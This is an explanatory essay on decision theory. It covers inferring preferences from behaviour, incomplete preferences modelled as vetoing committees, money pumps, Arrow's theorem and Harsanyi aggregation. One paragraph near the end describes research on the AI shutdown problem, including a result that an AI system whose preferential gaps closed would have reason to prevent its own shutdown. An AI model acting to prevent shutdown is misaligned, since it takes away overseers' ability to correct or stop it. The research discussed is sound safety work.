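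Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the description we would consider correct is longer, because it has to record how far the man falls short of his aims in each situation, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment they cite, people who had just looked at the last digits of their social security numbers let those digits influence how much they would pay for goods. A full description would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle in decision theory, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

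This last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann say their case for it is mostly qualitative, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable description. The measure also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct description is a single character. The result about the opposite man holds without the conjecture, as long as adding a minus sign makes a description only slightly longer in the chosen language.

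### Assumptions that would settle it

We don't suspect our friends of wanting poison. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what behaviour is sensible. They call these *normative assumptions*. Dennett's intentional stance includes one, since it starts by treating the thing in question as rational.

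A common assumption in machine learning is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better actions more often but make random mistakes. The probability of an action is then proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. With two actions,

P(refuse) / P(drink) = e^(R(refuse) − R(drink))

If the man refuses foul water about 88 per cent of the time, he refuses it about 7.4 times as often as he drinks it, so the reward for refusing is higher by about 2. This difference is enough to rank the two rewards. But we have also assumed a positive sign in front of the exponent. With a minus sign, we would infer from the same 88 per cent that drinking is better by 2, and we would again be describing a man who longs for poison but usually refuses it.

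Noisy rationality also goes wrong when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the late riser sincerely wants to run but sleeps in on 88 mornings out of 100. The formula assigns sleeping in a higher reward than running because it cannot represent a systematic bias. Owain Evans and colleagues built specific biases into the planner, such as planning only a short way ahead or overweighting the present, and inferred them together with the preferences. This approach can account for a late riser who wants to run, provided his bias is among those included.

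Another approach is to look inside the agent. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She has a full house, so Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win so that she can flatter his ego and seduce him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two explanations give her exactly opposite rewards and opposite estimates of who will win, and she is rational under both.

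Now suppose that Alice is following one of two programs, and we can read it. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both programs give the same answer in this hand, but Alice clearly wants the money only if she is following the first. We can tell this only if we know what the program's variables stand for. Somebody may have labelled them in a program, but in a brain we would have to find out what each pattern of activity represents before we could tell what Alice wants.

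### Preferences as expectations

Active inference, a framework from neuroscience, describes an agent's beliefs and preferences in the same terms but still keeps them separate. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues specify an agent by two probability distributions. A *prediction model* gives the probability of each course of events if the agent takes a certain action. A *preference model* gives the probability of each course of events if things go as the agent would like. The agent favours actions that bring its predictions close to its preferences, as if it expected to get what it wants and acted to fulfil that expectation.

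It does this by keeping two quantities low. *Risk* is the distance between the predicted and preferred distributions:

risk = sum over outcomes of predicted × ln(predicted / preferred)

*Ambiguity* is how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if the state of the world were fixed. Someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight is reducing ambiguity, because he can see there whether he has found them.

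Suppose the thirsty man's preference model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being healthy and 0.1 to being ill. He predicts a 0.8 probability of illness if he drinks from the foul well and 0.05 if he refuses. He can always tell whether he is ill, so ambiguity is zero. The risk is about 1.36 for drinking and 0.02 for refusing, so he refuses.

An expected utility maximiser with the same aims would refuse too, but the two models can predict different choices. If the man could guarantee his health, his risk would be ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. This is higher than when he had a 5 per cent chance of illness, because he is trying to match a distribution in which he is sometimes ill. Da Costa and colleagues point out that the logarithm of a preferred probability corresponds to a utility, and an agent that only maximised the average of that logarithm would choose certain health. The formula for risk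 also rewards a spread of outcomes.

Active inference still has separate models for predictions and preferences, and an observer has the same trouble telling them apart. Da Costa and colleagues state that any reward-trained agent that meets their physical assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with *some* pair of prediction and preference models. If the man drinks from the foul well, we can explain this with a prediction model in which the water is harmless or a preference model in which illness is likely.

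### What behaviour can rule out

Behaviour does rule out some combinations of aims, beliefs and ways of choosing. If the man drinks from the foul well, it can't be true that he wants above all to stay healthy, believes that the water will make him ill and does whatever best serves his aims. But any two of these could be true without the third, so we can't tell from his behaviour alone which to reject.

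Adding parts makes this harder. If we divide the late riser into an evening part and a morning part, we need a planner and a reward function for each, plus an arbitrator, and more combinations will fit the same behaviour. Someone who wants to show that wanting and judging are separate in him will do better with evidence about internal mechanisms, such as the effects of brain damage on thirst.

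## Incomplete preferences as a committee with vetoes

Some behaviour fits a committee better than it fits any single ranking, though behaviour alone can't show that a person has parts. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either one. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

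An indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free, but Wentworth's agent keeps what it has. Economists already had a rule for agents like this, which is to stay with the status quo unless they find something they prefer. For example, someone who can't compare two insurance policies keeps whichever one she already holds. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) credits the rule to Bewley and Mandler.

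### Both members must agree

We can give the pizzas numbers that never contradict the agent's preferences, such as 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function. But we would predict from these numbers that the agent trades pepperoni for mushroom, which it refuses to do. If we swap the 1 and the 2, we wrongly predict that it trades mushroom for pepperoni.

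Wentworth's alternative is a committee of two members who must both agree to any change. One wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping.

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each member approves any swap that doesn't lower their own number. Nobody objects to adding a topping, but the pepperoni lover vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom lover vetoes the reverse. The committee therefore makes the same trades as the agent, and neither has a hidden preference between the two toppings.

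### How many members it takes

A committee can reproduce the preferences of any agent with a finite list of options, as long as those preferences contain no cycle. Without cycles, the options can always be put in a line so that whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred one comes later. If the agent has no preference between two options, the first comes later in one such line and the second comes later in another.

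The committee has one member for each way of ranking all the options that is consistent with the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers B to A, every member ranks B higher, so they all approve swapping A for B. If the agent has no preference between them, at least one member objects to swapping A for B and at least one objects to swapping B for A. A finite list of options has finitely many rankings, so the committee is also finite.

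Most of these members are usually unnecessary. The smallest number that reproduces the agent's preferences is their *order dimension*, which for the pizzas is two. Two members are no longer enough if we add olives and the agent always welcomes another topping but never gives one up to get others. The agent won't exchange olives alone for pepperoni and mushroom together, so some member must rank olives alone above that pair. Some member must also rank pepperoni alone above olives and mushroom together.

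The member who defends olives alone can't also defend pepperoni alone. If she did, she would rank olives alone above pepperoni with mushroom, and so above pepperoni alone. She would also rank pepperoni alone above olives with mushroom, and so above olives alone. She would then rank olives alone above itself, which is impossible. Mushroom alone needs its own defender for the same reason, so the committee has three members. With infinitely many options, it may need infinitely many members.

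### Markets and hidden states

Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Suppose a market has two traders, and one spends all her money on fish while the other spends all his on bread. A fish and a loaf each cost £1, and the traders have £100 between them. If earlier deals left her with £70, together they buy 70 fish and 30 loaves. If earlier deals left her with £30, they buy 30 fish and 70 loaves.

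A single shopper with £100 and a strict ranking of baskets would buy the same basket both times. The market's purchases also depend on who has the money, and therefore on how they got it. Economists say that such a market has no *representative agent*, meaning no single utility maximiser whose choices match the market's.

We can still describe the market as a committee if we count the two distributions of wealth as different states. The market never moves directly from one to the other, because the fish buyer won't hand over £40 for nothing. So it has no preference between them and stays in whichever it is in.

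Wentworth suggests splitting states for any agent whose preferences depend on its past. If an agent prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia, we split "being in New York" into two states. This needs some restraint, because if we split states freely enough, any behaviour will fit some committee, just as any behaviour fits some utility function over histories. In the market, at least, we could find the extra states by looking at the traders' bank accounts.

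### Committees that rank lotteries

Wentworth left uncertainty out of his argument and called it a wide-open problem. For lotteries with known probabilities, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had published a related result in 2004. They dropped completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. What remains, as Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains, is a set U of utility functions in place of a single one:

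the agent finds L at least as good as M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every u in U

Here L and M are lotteries, and we calculate expected utility separately for each u. Evren compares this agent to a coalition of people who respect the Pareto rule.

The set of utility functions may be infinite even with finitely many prizes. For each function, a flat boundary separates the lotteries ranked above a given lottery from the rest. If the lotteries the agent prefers to the given one fill a region with a curved edge, no finite number of flat boundaries can reproduce that edge.

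A committee of this kind can agree about gambles even when it is divided about their possible outcomes. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) considers someone who can't rank a career in law against one in poetry, even if either pays a dollar more. She must choose between two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Lawyer | Poet |
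| Second gamble | Poet, plus $1 | Lawyer, plus $1 |

She has no preference between the two gambles' outcomes, whichever way the coin lands. Still, Francis and Gustafsson argue that she should prefer the second gamble, because it offers the same chances of the same careers with more money. Every member of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's committee would agree, because each gives the two careers equal weight in both gambles and only the extra dollar makes a difference.

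### The pepperoni John and David missed

In 2019 Wentworth thought that a committee with vetoes wastes nothing. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that this was wrong, and in 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*. Their committee consists of themselves, and these are their utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
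| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy for it. John vetoes the trade. If they had accepted, they would have had the chance to trade the anchovy for pepperoni, but David would have vetoed that. So they keep the mushroom, even though both would rather have pepperoni.

Philosophers call this a *single-sweetening money pump*. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a sweetening of an option is just like the original except better in some respect the agent cares about. Here pepperoni takes the place of a sweetened mushroom pizza. The name "money pump" is a little misleading, because John and David have only missed an improvement, whereas the woman with the cottages lost money.

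John and David have a preferential gap between mushroom and anchovy, since replacing the mushroom with something they both like better still doesn't make them prefer either option. *Why Not Subagents?* calls this pattern *strong incompleteness* and argues that they can gain by getting rid of it.

### A contract with a lottery in it

Before any offers arrive, John promises not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy. In return, David promises not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now rank the pizzas in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Adding the two columns of the table gives the same order. A theorem of John Harsanyi's singles out this way of combining preferences.

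Whether both gain from the contract depends on which offers they expect. Suppose that over the next year they expect to hold mushroom and be offered anchovy on 10 evenings, and to hold anchovy and be offered pepperoni on 30. Under the contract, they would accept all these offers. David would gain 20 from the switches to anchovy and lose 30 from the switches to pepperoni, so he won't sign.

They can solve this by drawing lots when they sign, so that David gives up his veto with probability one third. On average, 10 of the 30 anchovy pizzas then become pepperoni, while 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy. The expected number of anchovy pizzas is still 30. On average, the contract has replaced 10 mushroom pizzas with 10 pepperoni ones, and John and David each gain 10.

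Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available wherever there is strong incompleteness. The members adjust one of the two probabilities until the expected amount of the unranked option is the same as before. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that preferences without strong incompleteness fit a single utility function, if we count any remaining lack of preference as a tie. So a committee that keeps making these contracts tends towards one utility function.

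They apply this to markets too. If a market has no representative agent, its traders are missing gains they could share, and someone could charge a fee for arranging the contracts. Economists who deny that there is a representative agent should therefore explain why nobody has done so.

### What the contract takes for granted

Wentworth and Lorell offer their argument as a sketch and list several of its weak points. One is that it requires John and David to expect the same offers. If David expects many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than John does, there may be no probability that suits them both. They might be able to bet with each other instead, but that would need a different contract.

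The parties must also be free to make any contract they like, and their negotiations must not break down. The contract must be binding, because John will still want to use his veto when someone offers anchovy for his mushroom pizza. Two friends can hold each other to a promise, but it is harder to see what would hold the late riser's morning part to a deal with his evening part.

Finally, when John and David trade, they consider only the pizza on offer and not what they could exchange it for later, yet when they sign the contract, they plan for a whole series of trades. Wentworth and Lorell call this odd combination inconsistent myopia. They think it makes sense if somebody else does the planning, such as a designer who chooses a shortsighted agent's preferences in advance. Evolution or the training of an AI system might have the same effect.

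They could also make the members farsighted throughout, by replacing each pizza's utility with its value as something to trade. If vegetarians often offer sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza is worth having even to people who don't like mushrooms. But its value falls as the evening goes on, and also if fewer vegetarians turn up than expected, so the contract would have to allow for such changes.

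### Looking one trade ahead

Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had tested only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a shortsighted rule under which any member can veto any trade. He proposed another, the *Caprice Rule*, under which the agent rejects a series of trades if another available series ends in an outcome at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. The agent then chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

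Suppose that John and David follow this rule and know that they can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. They can't keep the mushroom, because both prefer pepperoni. So they make the first trade, and then they may either keep the anchovy or trade it for pepperoni. They no longer miss out on the improvement, and they still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

If the agent doesn't see the second offer coming, the rule allows it to keep the mushroom. But if it keeps the mushroom, it won't know that it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares the agent to someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

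Wentworth answered that an agent may look ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley replied that such an agent can treat the anchovy as a gamble with some chance of ending in pepperoni. If it prefers either the gamble or the mushroom, it chooses the one it prefers, and if it has no preference, neither choice is dominated.

Thornley accepts that a farsighted designer can sometimes get better results from a shortsighted agent by completing the agent's preferences. That could matter a great deal if training works like such a designer. But it doesn't show that a capable agent would complete its own preferences to avoid losses. As he points out in *There are no coherence theorems*, money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. Francis and Gustafsson add that the arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best arguments against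 cyclic preferences.

### Fifty dollars in the other box

Planning ahead is not always enough, because an agent may reach a later choice and no longer have any reason to follow its plan. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley discusses a puzzle of this kind by the philosopher Brian Hedden. Suppose a woman can't rank a scuba holiday against a safari, and she still can't if $50 is added to either one. On Monday she must put $50 into one of two boxes, each holding tickets for a different one of the holidays. On Tuesday she takes one of the boxes.

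Suppose she puts the money in with the safari. On Tuesday she has no preference between the safari with $50 and the scuba holiday without it, so it seems she may take the scuba holiday. But then she loses $50 that she could have kept by putting it in with the scuba tickets on Monday.

She could plan on Monday to take the safari and then stick to the plan. Adam Elga objects that someone who was simply offered the same two boxes on Tuesday could take either, and it is odd for the woman to have less freedom than this person when their preferences are the same. Sarah Moss suggests that the woman could instead identify with one complete ranking that fits her preferences and choose by it from then on. That would save the $50, but she would be acting as if her preferences were complete.

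In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proposes a rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. The agent first finds the available plans that are acceptable by its present preferences, then chooses any of these that wasn't worse than another plan available at an earlier point. On Tuesday both boxes are acceptable to the woman. But on Monday the scuba holiday without the money was worse than the scuba holiday with it, so she takes the safari.

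Petersen adapts a rule from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) to decide which plans are acceptable. The agent discards every option that it ranks below another, and then any option that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. The second step matters only if the agent's preferences are not transitive. Petersen allows such preferences, provided that no circle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference.

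Petersen proves that an agent with such preferences who follows the rule never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain. The result covers agents who choose the best plan at each step and reconsider later, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. It also covers agents who work backwards from their last choice, without that restriction. A shortsighted agent with these preferences can't be forced into a sure loss when it faces no uncertainty, but it may still accept one through an arbitrary choice.

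Elga's complaint applies to this rule too, since what the woman may do on Tuesday still depends on what she could have had on Monday. In its favour, the rule only narrows her choice among options that her preferences leave open, so it never requires her to take something she likes less.

### Acting as if the gap had closed

After enough decisions, an agent that follows such a rule might behave just like one with complete preferences. Petersen calls this *trammelling*. It can happen when new options come as a surprise. Suppose the woman chooses a plain safari over a scuba holiday with $50. The travel agent then unexpectedly offers to exchange the safari for the scuba holiday without the money. She has no preference between the two, but a natural extension of Petersen's rule forbids the exchange because she has already turned down a better scuba holiday, so she acts as if she preferred the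 safari.

Petersen proves that this has a limit if preference and comparability are both transitive. The options then fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many surprises the agent meets, it can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. For the woman, these options include the best scuba holiday and the best safari. The proof doesn't cover surprises combined with chance events.

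For choices that the agent foresees, Petersen relies on a conceptual argument. In Petersen's example, a mule that can't compare hay with water picks one arbitrarily and sets off. If it heads for the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along.

Wentworth was not convinced. He argued that once the mule sets off for the hay, it acts as if it ranked hay above water, so its preferences might as well have become complete at the start. He cares more about what an agent ends up doing than about which plans it would have accepted beforehand.

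Petersen answers that a complete ranking still predicts the wrong choices. Suppose that, when offered a scuba holiday, the same holiday with $50, and a safari, the woman sometimes takes the scuba holiday with $50 and sometimes the safari. If her preferences were complete, those two would have to be tied, and adding $50 to the safari as well would break the tie. She would then always choose the safari with $50, but in fact she still sometimes goes scuba diving. An observer can invent a complete ranking to explain any single decision she makes, but no complete ranking predicts both patterns.

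Thornley raises a different worry, that an agent may not mind closing a gap even if keeping it causes no loss. An agent usually has a reason to keep its preferences, because with different ones it would make choices that it now considers worse. That reason doesn't apply to a gap. If the woman came to prefer safaris to scuba holidays, she would choose safaris, and she has no objection to that now.

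According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), AI designers want systems that neither block an off switch nor cause someone to use it. Thornley hopes to achieve this by giving systems preferential gaps between being shut down earlier and later. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) uses Thornley's assumptions to show that if those gaps closed, a system that expected to do more good by staying on would have a reason to prevent its shutdown.

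### Is anyone on the committee?

John and David are two people, and a market's traders exist whether or not an economist models them. But the committee for the agent that likes toppings may be only a way of writing down its preferences. We can't infer from the agent's behaviour how many members the committee has. We could add a third whose utilities are the average of the other two members' utilities. She would object to a swap only when at least one of them already did, so she would never change the outcome.

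A set of utility functions can also represent selves that don't have to agree. Evren proves a theorem for a somewhat different class of preferences, in which each utility function corresponds to a pattern of choices that the agent might follow. He thinks of this agent as having several selves, any of which may determine what it does. Both theorems are about a single decision maker, and neither shows that parts of the agent bargain with each other.

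The contract argument can apply even without real members to sign the contract, because a single agent with the same preferences could have a reason to bind itself. If it trades by the veto rule, the lottery would give it some pepperoni in place of mushroom and leave its expected amount of anchovy unchanged, and it prefers that result. If it plans ahead by Thornley's rule or Petersen's, it already avoids the missed improvements that made the contract attractive. The argument therefore depends on how the agent chooses, whether or not it has members.

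Wentworth goes further and suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers. He imagines an AI system that could work out a person's preferences from a complete map of the connections in her brain. He would bet that it finds several optimisers negotiating with one another rather than one, though he expects that neither picture is complete.

Real members can also be absent. If David is ill one evening, John will trade anchovy for pepperoni as soon as someone offers. Suppose a woman has always refused to trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, but after a brain injury she refuses only to trade pepperoni for mushroom. If another patient with a different injury refused only to trade mushroom for pepperoni, we would have some evidence that two separate mechanisms had been blocking the trades.

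## Combining several rankings into one

If each member of a committee can veto a change, the committee often keeps the status quo. If the members decide by majority vote instead, they can choose between any two options, as long as their number is odd and nobody is indifferent. But a series of such votes may not produce a ranking of all the options, even when every member has ranked them.

### Three marriage candidates

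The mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, give the descriptions:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

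A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. A student who gives each criterion one vote will therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Seventeen students chose in exactly this circle, and none chose in the opposite one. The other 45 had transitive preferences, and 21 of those ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) suggested that the 17 were using majority rule. He also drew the much broader conclusion that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately.

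If every student had tossed a coin for each pair, about 16 would have chosen in a circle, which is close to the actual 17. But half of those 16 would have gone the other way round, so the evidence is the direction of the circles rather than their number. The direction could also arise if each student looked at only one criterion for each pair, picked at random. She would then choose A over B two times out of three, and likewise B over C and C over A. Out of 62 such students, we would expect about 18 to go round May's way and 2 the other way, though none of them is counting votes. This can't fully explain the results, because only about 9 of the 62 would rank the candidates by intelligence, and 21 of May's students did.

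*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reexamines a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argues that there is still no clear evidence that individuals have intransitive preferences. So we don't know how often people decide by taking a vote among their own criteria.

For someone who does, the order of comparisons can determine the choice. If she compares A with C first, C wins but then loses to B, so she chooses B. If she starts with A and B, she ends up with C. Requiring a bigger majority doesn't always prevent this. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that with twelve options, the comparisons can still go in a circle even when an option must win on eleven criteria out of twelve, a margin that would make it very tempting to choose.

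### Arrow's conditions within one person

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority rule. His theorem covers any rule that turns several rankings of three or more options into one. He had voters in mind, but the rankings could equally come from the parts of one person, or from the criteria she cares about. His conditions would then be:

1. The rule works whatever rankings the parts have.
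2. The whole's ranking is complete and transitive.
3. If every part prefers one option to another, so does the whole (the Pareto condition).
4. The whole's ranking of two options depends only on how the parts rank those two.
5. No part is a dictator, whose preferences the whole shares whatever the other parts prefer.

No rule satisfies all five.

May's candidates illustrate the last step of a common proof. Suppose that intelligence and looks always prevail when they agree. Both put B above C, so the whole does too. If the whole also puts A above C, intelligence prevails alone, because looks and wealth both put C above A. Otherwise the whole ranks C at least as high as A, so by transitivity it puts B above A. Looks then prevails alone, because intelligence and wealth both put A above B. Arrow showed that a part which prevails alone on one pair must do so on every pair, so in either case one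 part is a dictator.

A person might avoid this result if her parts never disagreed in the pattern that produces cycles. Suppose three considerations bear on when to get up, and each ranks one hour highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it. Majority rule then produces no cycles. But partners, jobs and cottages differ in many ways, so the same criteria can rank a new set of options in almost any pattern.

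A dictator is the hardest option to accept in a society, but within one person a dictator wrongs nobody, and Plato thought that reason ought to rule. The objection is that the person may choose badly. For example, a student who chooses a partner strictly by intelligence will turn down someone rich and charming for someone poor and boring who is slightly cleverer.

Others would give up the second condition. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. Peter Fishburn took a similar view of groups in 1970, because he thought majority rule was too attractive to abandon. A committee with vetoes gives up completeness instead. In either case, the parts still don't form an agent with a utility function.

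### Do desires share a scale?

The remaining condition, the fourth, limits the rule to rankings, so it can't take account of how strong each preference is. A criterion that slightly favours A counts as much as one that strongly favours B. Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people.

Combining rankings looks easier within one mind than across several people. A man with a toothache and a headache usually knows which is worse, but he can't compare his toothache with his neighbour's headache in the same way. People can also ask themselves how much money they would give up for better looks. Bar-Hillel and Margalit think that people are more inclined to make such trade-offs once they notice that their choices form a cycle.

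But the man can compare his two pains because he feels both of them. If his parts are subagents with their own utility functions, comparing their utilities is as hard as comparing those of two people. The comparison therefore gets harder the more the parts resemble agents.

Weighting desires by how much the agent cares about each may be circular. When a woman says that she cares more about a cottage's view than about the journey, she may only mean that she would choose the cottage with the view. We would then know her overall ranking, but not how it arose from her separate desires. To explain that, we would have to measure each desire without setting it against the other. For example, we could find out how far a man will walk for water when he is thirsty but not hungry, and for bread when he is hungry but not thirsty. Suppose he walks three kilometres for the water and one for the bread.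 If he then reliably takes the water when he needs both and can have only one, we have some reason to treat the distances as a common scale.

### Counting by rows or by columns

Someone who holds a vote among her parts also has to decide which parts get a vote. In *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, Nurmi imagines a person who must appoint either A or B as professor. Each of three advisers tells him which applicant is better at research, at teaching and at raising funds.

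| | Research | Teaching | Funds | Adviser's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | A | B | A | A |
| Second adviser | A | A | B | A |
| Third adviser | B | B | B | B |
| Majority on each merit | A | B | B | |

A wins by two to one if he counts advisers, but B wins by two to one if he counts merits. Nurmi concludes that a sensible person might have no preference between the two applicants. The example also gives us a reason not to assume that a mind comes already divided into voters. We could sort the thirsty man's thoughts by object or by mode, and that choice might change the result of a vote among the groups.

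### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi found conditions under which parts do add up. Suppose that each part has preferences over lotteries that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so does the whole. They all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that the whole is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every part is. Then the whole's utility function must have the form

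u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

where each w is the weight of one part and c is a constant that makes no difference to any choice. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, add that no weight needs to be negative if the whole also finds a lottery at least as good as another whenever every part does. We may not always want this stronger condition. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines a group in which everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, where it may be right to do the opposite of what he wants. Similarly, a person might count the satisfaction of a spiteful urge as a cost.

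Suppose the woman who was going round in circles between three cottages has two parts, one that cares only about the view and one that cares only about the journey. Suppose also that her options now include a barn with an average view.

| Cottage | View | Journey | Sum with weights of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mill | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Farm | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Barn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

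With these weights she chooses the mill, and the circle is gone.

To see why she has to add, suppose she can choose either the barn or a coin toss between the lighthouse and the farm. The barn gives each part 0.5, and the toss gives each part 0.5 on average. Neither part prefers one option to the other, so under Harsanyi's conditions she can't either. But if she multiplied the two numbers, the barn would score 0.25 and the other two cottages 0, so she would prefer the barn. The conditions therefore rule out multiplying, along with every other method that rewards an even split for its own sake.

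The economist Peter Diamond objected to this in the case of a society. If only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving it to one of them, but a weighted sum rates the two methods as equally good. The objection is weaker for the woman choosing a cottage, because it would be odd for her to toss a coin between the lighthouse and the farm to give her wish for a short journey a fair chance. If her parts are not people, Harsanyi's conditions are easier to accept for one mind than for a society.

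### What fixes the weights

Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, given the whole's preferences, but it doesn't determine which weights to use when we know only the parts' preferences.

This is not much of a problem for a forecaster, who can infer the weights from what the whole agent chooses. If the woman is indifferent between the lighthouse and the farm, the two weights in the table are equal, and we can predict that she will choose the mill over either. But the weights have no meaning apart from the units of the scores. If we scored the view out of 10, we would have to divide its weight by ten to get the same predictions.

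Someone who wants to derive the whole from its parts needs another method. An obvious one is to give each part's worst option 0 and its best 1, as in the table, and then weight the parts equally. Suppose the woman now hears of a castle with an average view, six hours from the station. Its journey scores 0, and the score for the lighthouse's one-hour journey rises to 0.88. The lighthouse now has an unweighted total of 1.88 to the farm's 1, although the two were tied until she heard of the castle, which she would never take.

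Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, describes a method due to the economist Philippe Mongin, in which the rule for combining the parts uses their utility functions, not just the preferences those functions represent. The whole's ranking of two options may depend only on the utilities the parts assign to those two. Mongin showed that if the rule also satisfies Harsanyi's condition about indifference, and doesn't treat every pair of options as a tie, it must use the same weights whatever the parts' utilities are. If it treats the parts as interchangeable, the weights are equal. But doubling one part's utilities doubles its influence, so anyone who uses such a rule must already have put the parts on a common scale.

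Danan also shows that the method fails when the parts have preferential gaps: a rule that meets conditions of this kind can't always give the whole agent preferences that are complete and satisfy the independence axiom. This matters for people who can't compare some of the things they want, because their parts may have gaps too.

### A duel that both sides want

So far the parts have agreed about the facts. Suppose that two men are considering a duel, and each is 90 per cent sure that he will win. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. By his own reckoning, each gets

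0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

so both want to fight, and the Pareto condition requires the pair of them, taken as a whole, to want it too. But one man will win and the other will lose. If the whole weights them equally and adds up their utilities, it gets 1 − 5 = −4 whatever it thinks of their chances. It can favour the duel only if one man has more than five sixths of the weight and it is confident enough that he will win.

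Economists call this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, because the men agree only because they disagree about who will be killed. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) report in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that Mongin proved in 1995 that the whole can't satisfy the Pareto condition when people have different beliefs, if the whole has a single probability function and a single utility function, as in Savage's theory. Danan and colleagues list several related results, including one that Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish published in 1989. The exceptions include a whole that copies one of its parts.

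Something similar could happen in one person. Suppose a woman who has given up smoking buys a packet of cigarettes to keep in a drawer. One part of her favours this because it expects her to leave the packet alone and prove that she is cured, and another because it expects her to be smoking again by Friday. This assumes that both parts are subagents with beliefs, which mere drives don't have.

In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto condition only where the parts agree about the relevant probabilities, so it does not apply to the duel. They showed that the whole's utilities are then a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of the parts' beliefs.

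Pivato and Tchouante give a case where even the restricted condition leads to the wrong choice. Ann and Bob both start out assigning probabilities of 49 per cent to *r*, 2 per cent to *s* and 49 per cent to *t*. They can choose an act that pays each of them 100 unless *s* is true, or one that pays each of them 100 only if *s* is true. Ann privately learns that *t* is false, and Bob privately learns that *r* is false. Each now gives *s* a probability of about 4 per cent. Because they agree about *s*, the restricted condition requires them to take the first act. But their combined evidence shows that *s* is true, so that act pays nothing. Parts of a mind that shared their conclusions but not their evidence could make the same mistake.

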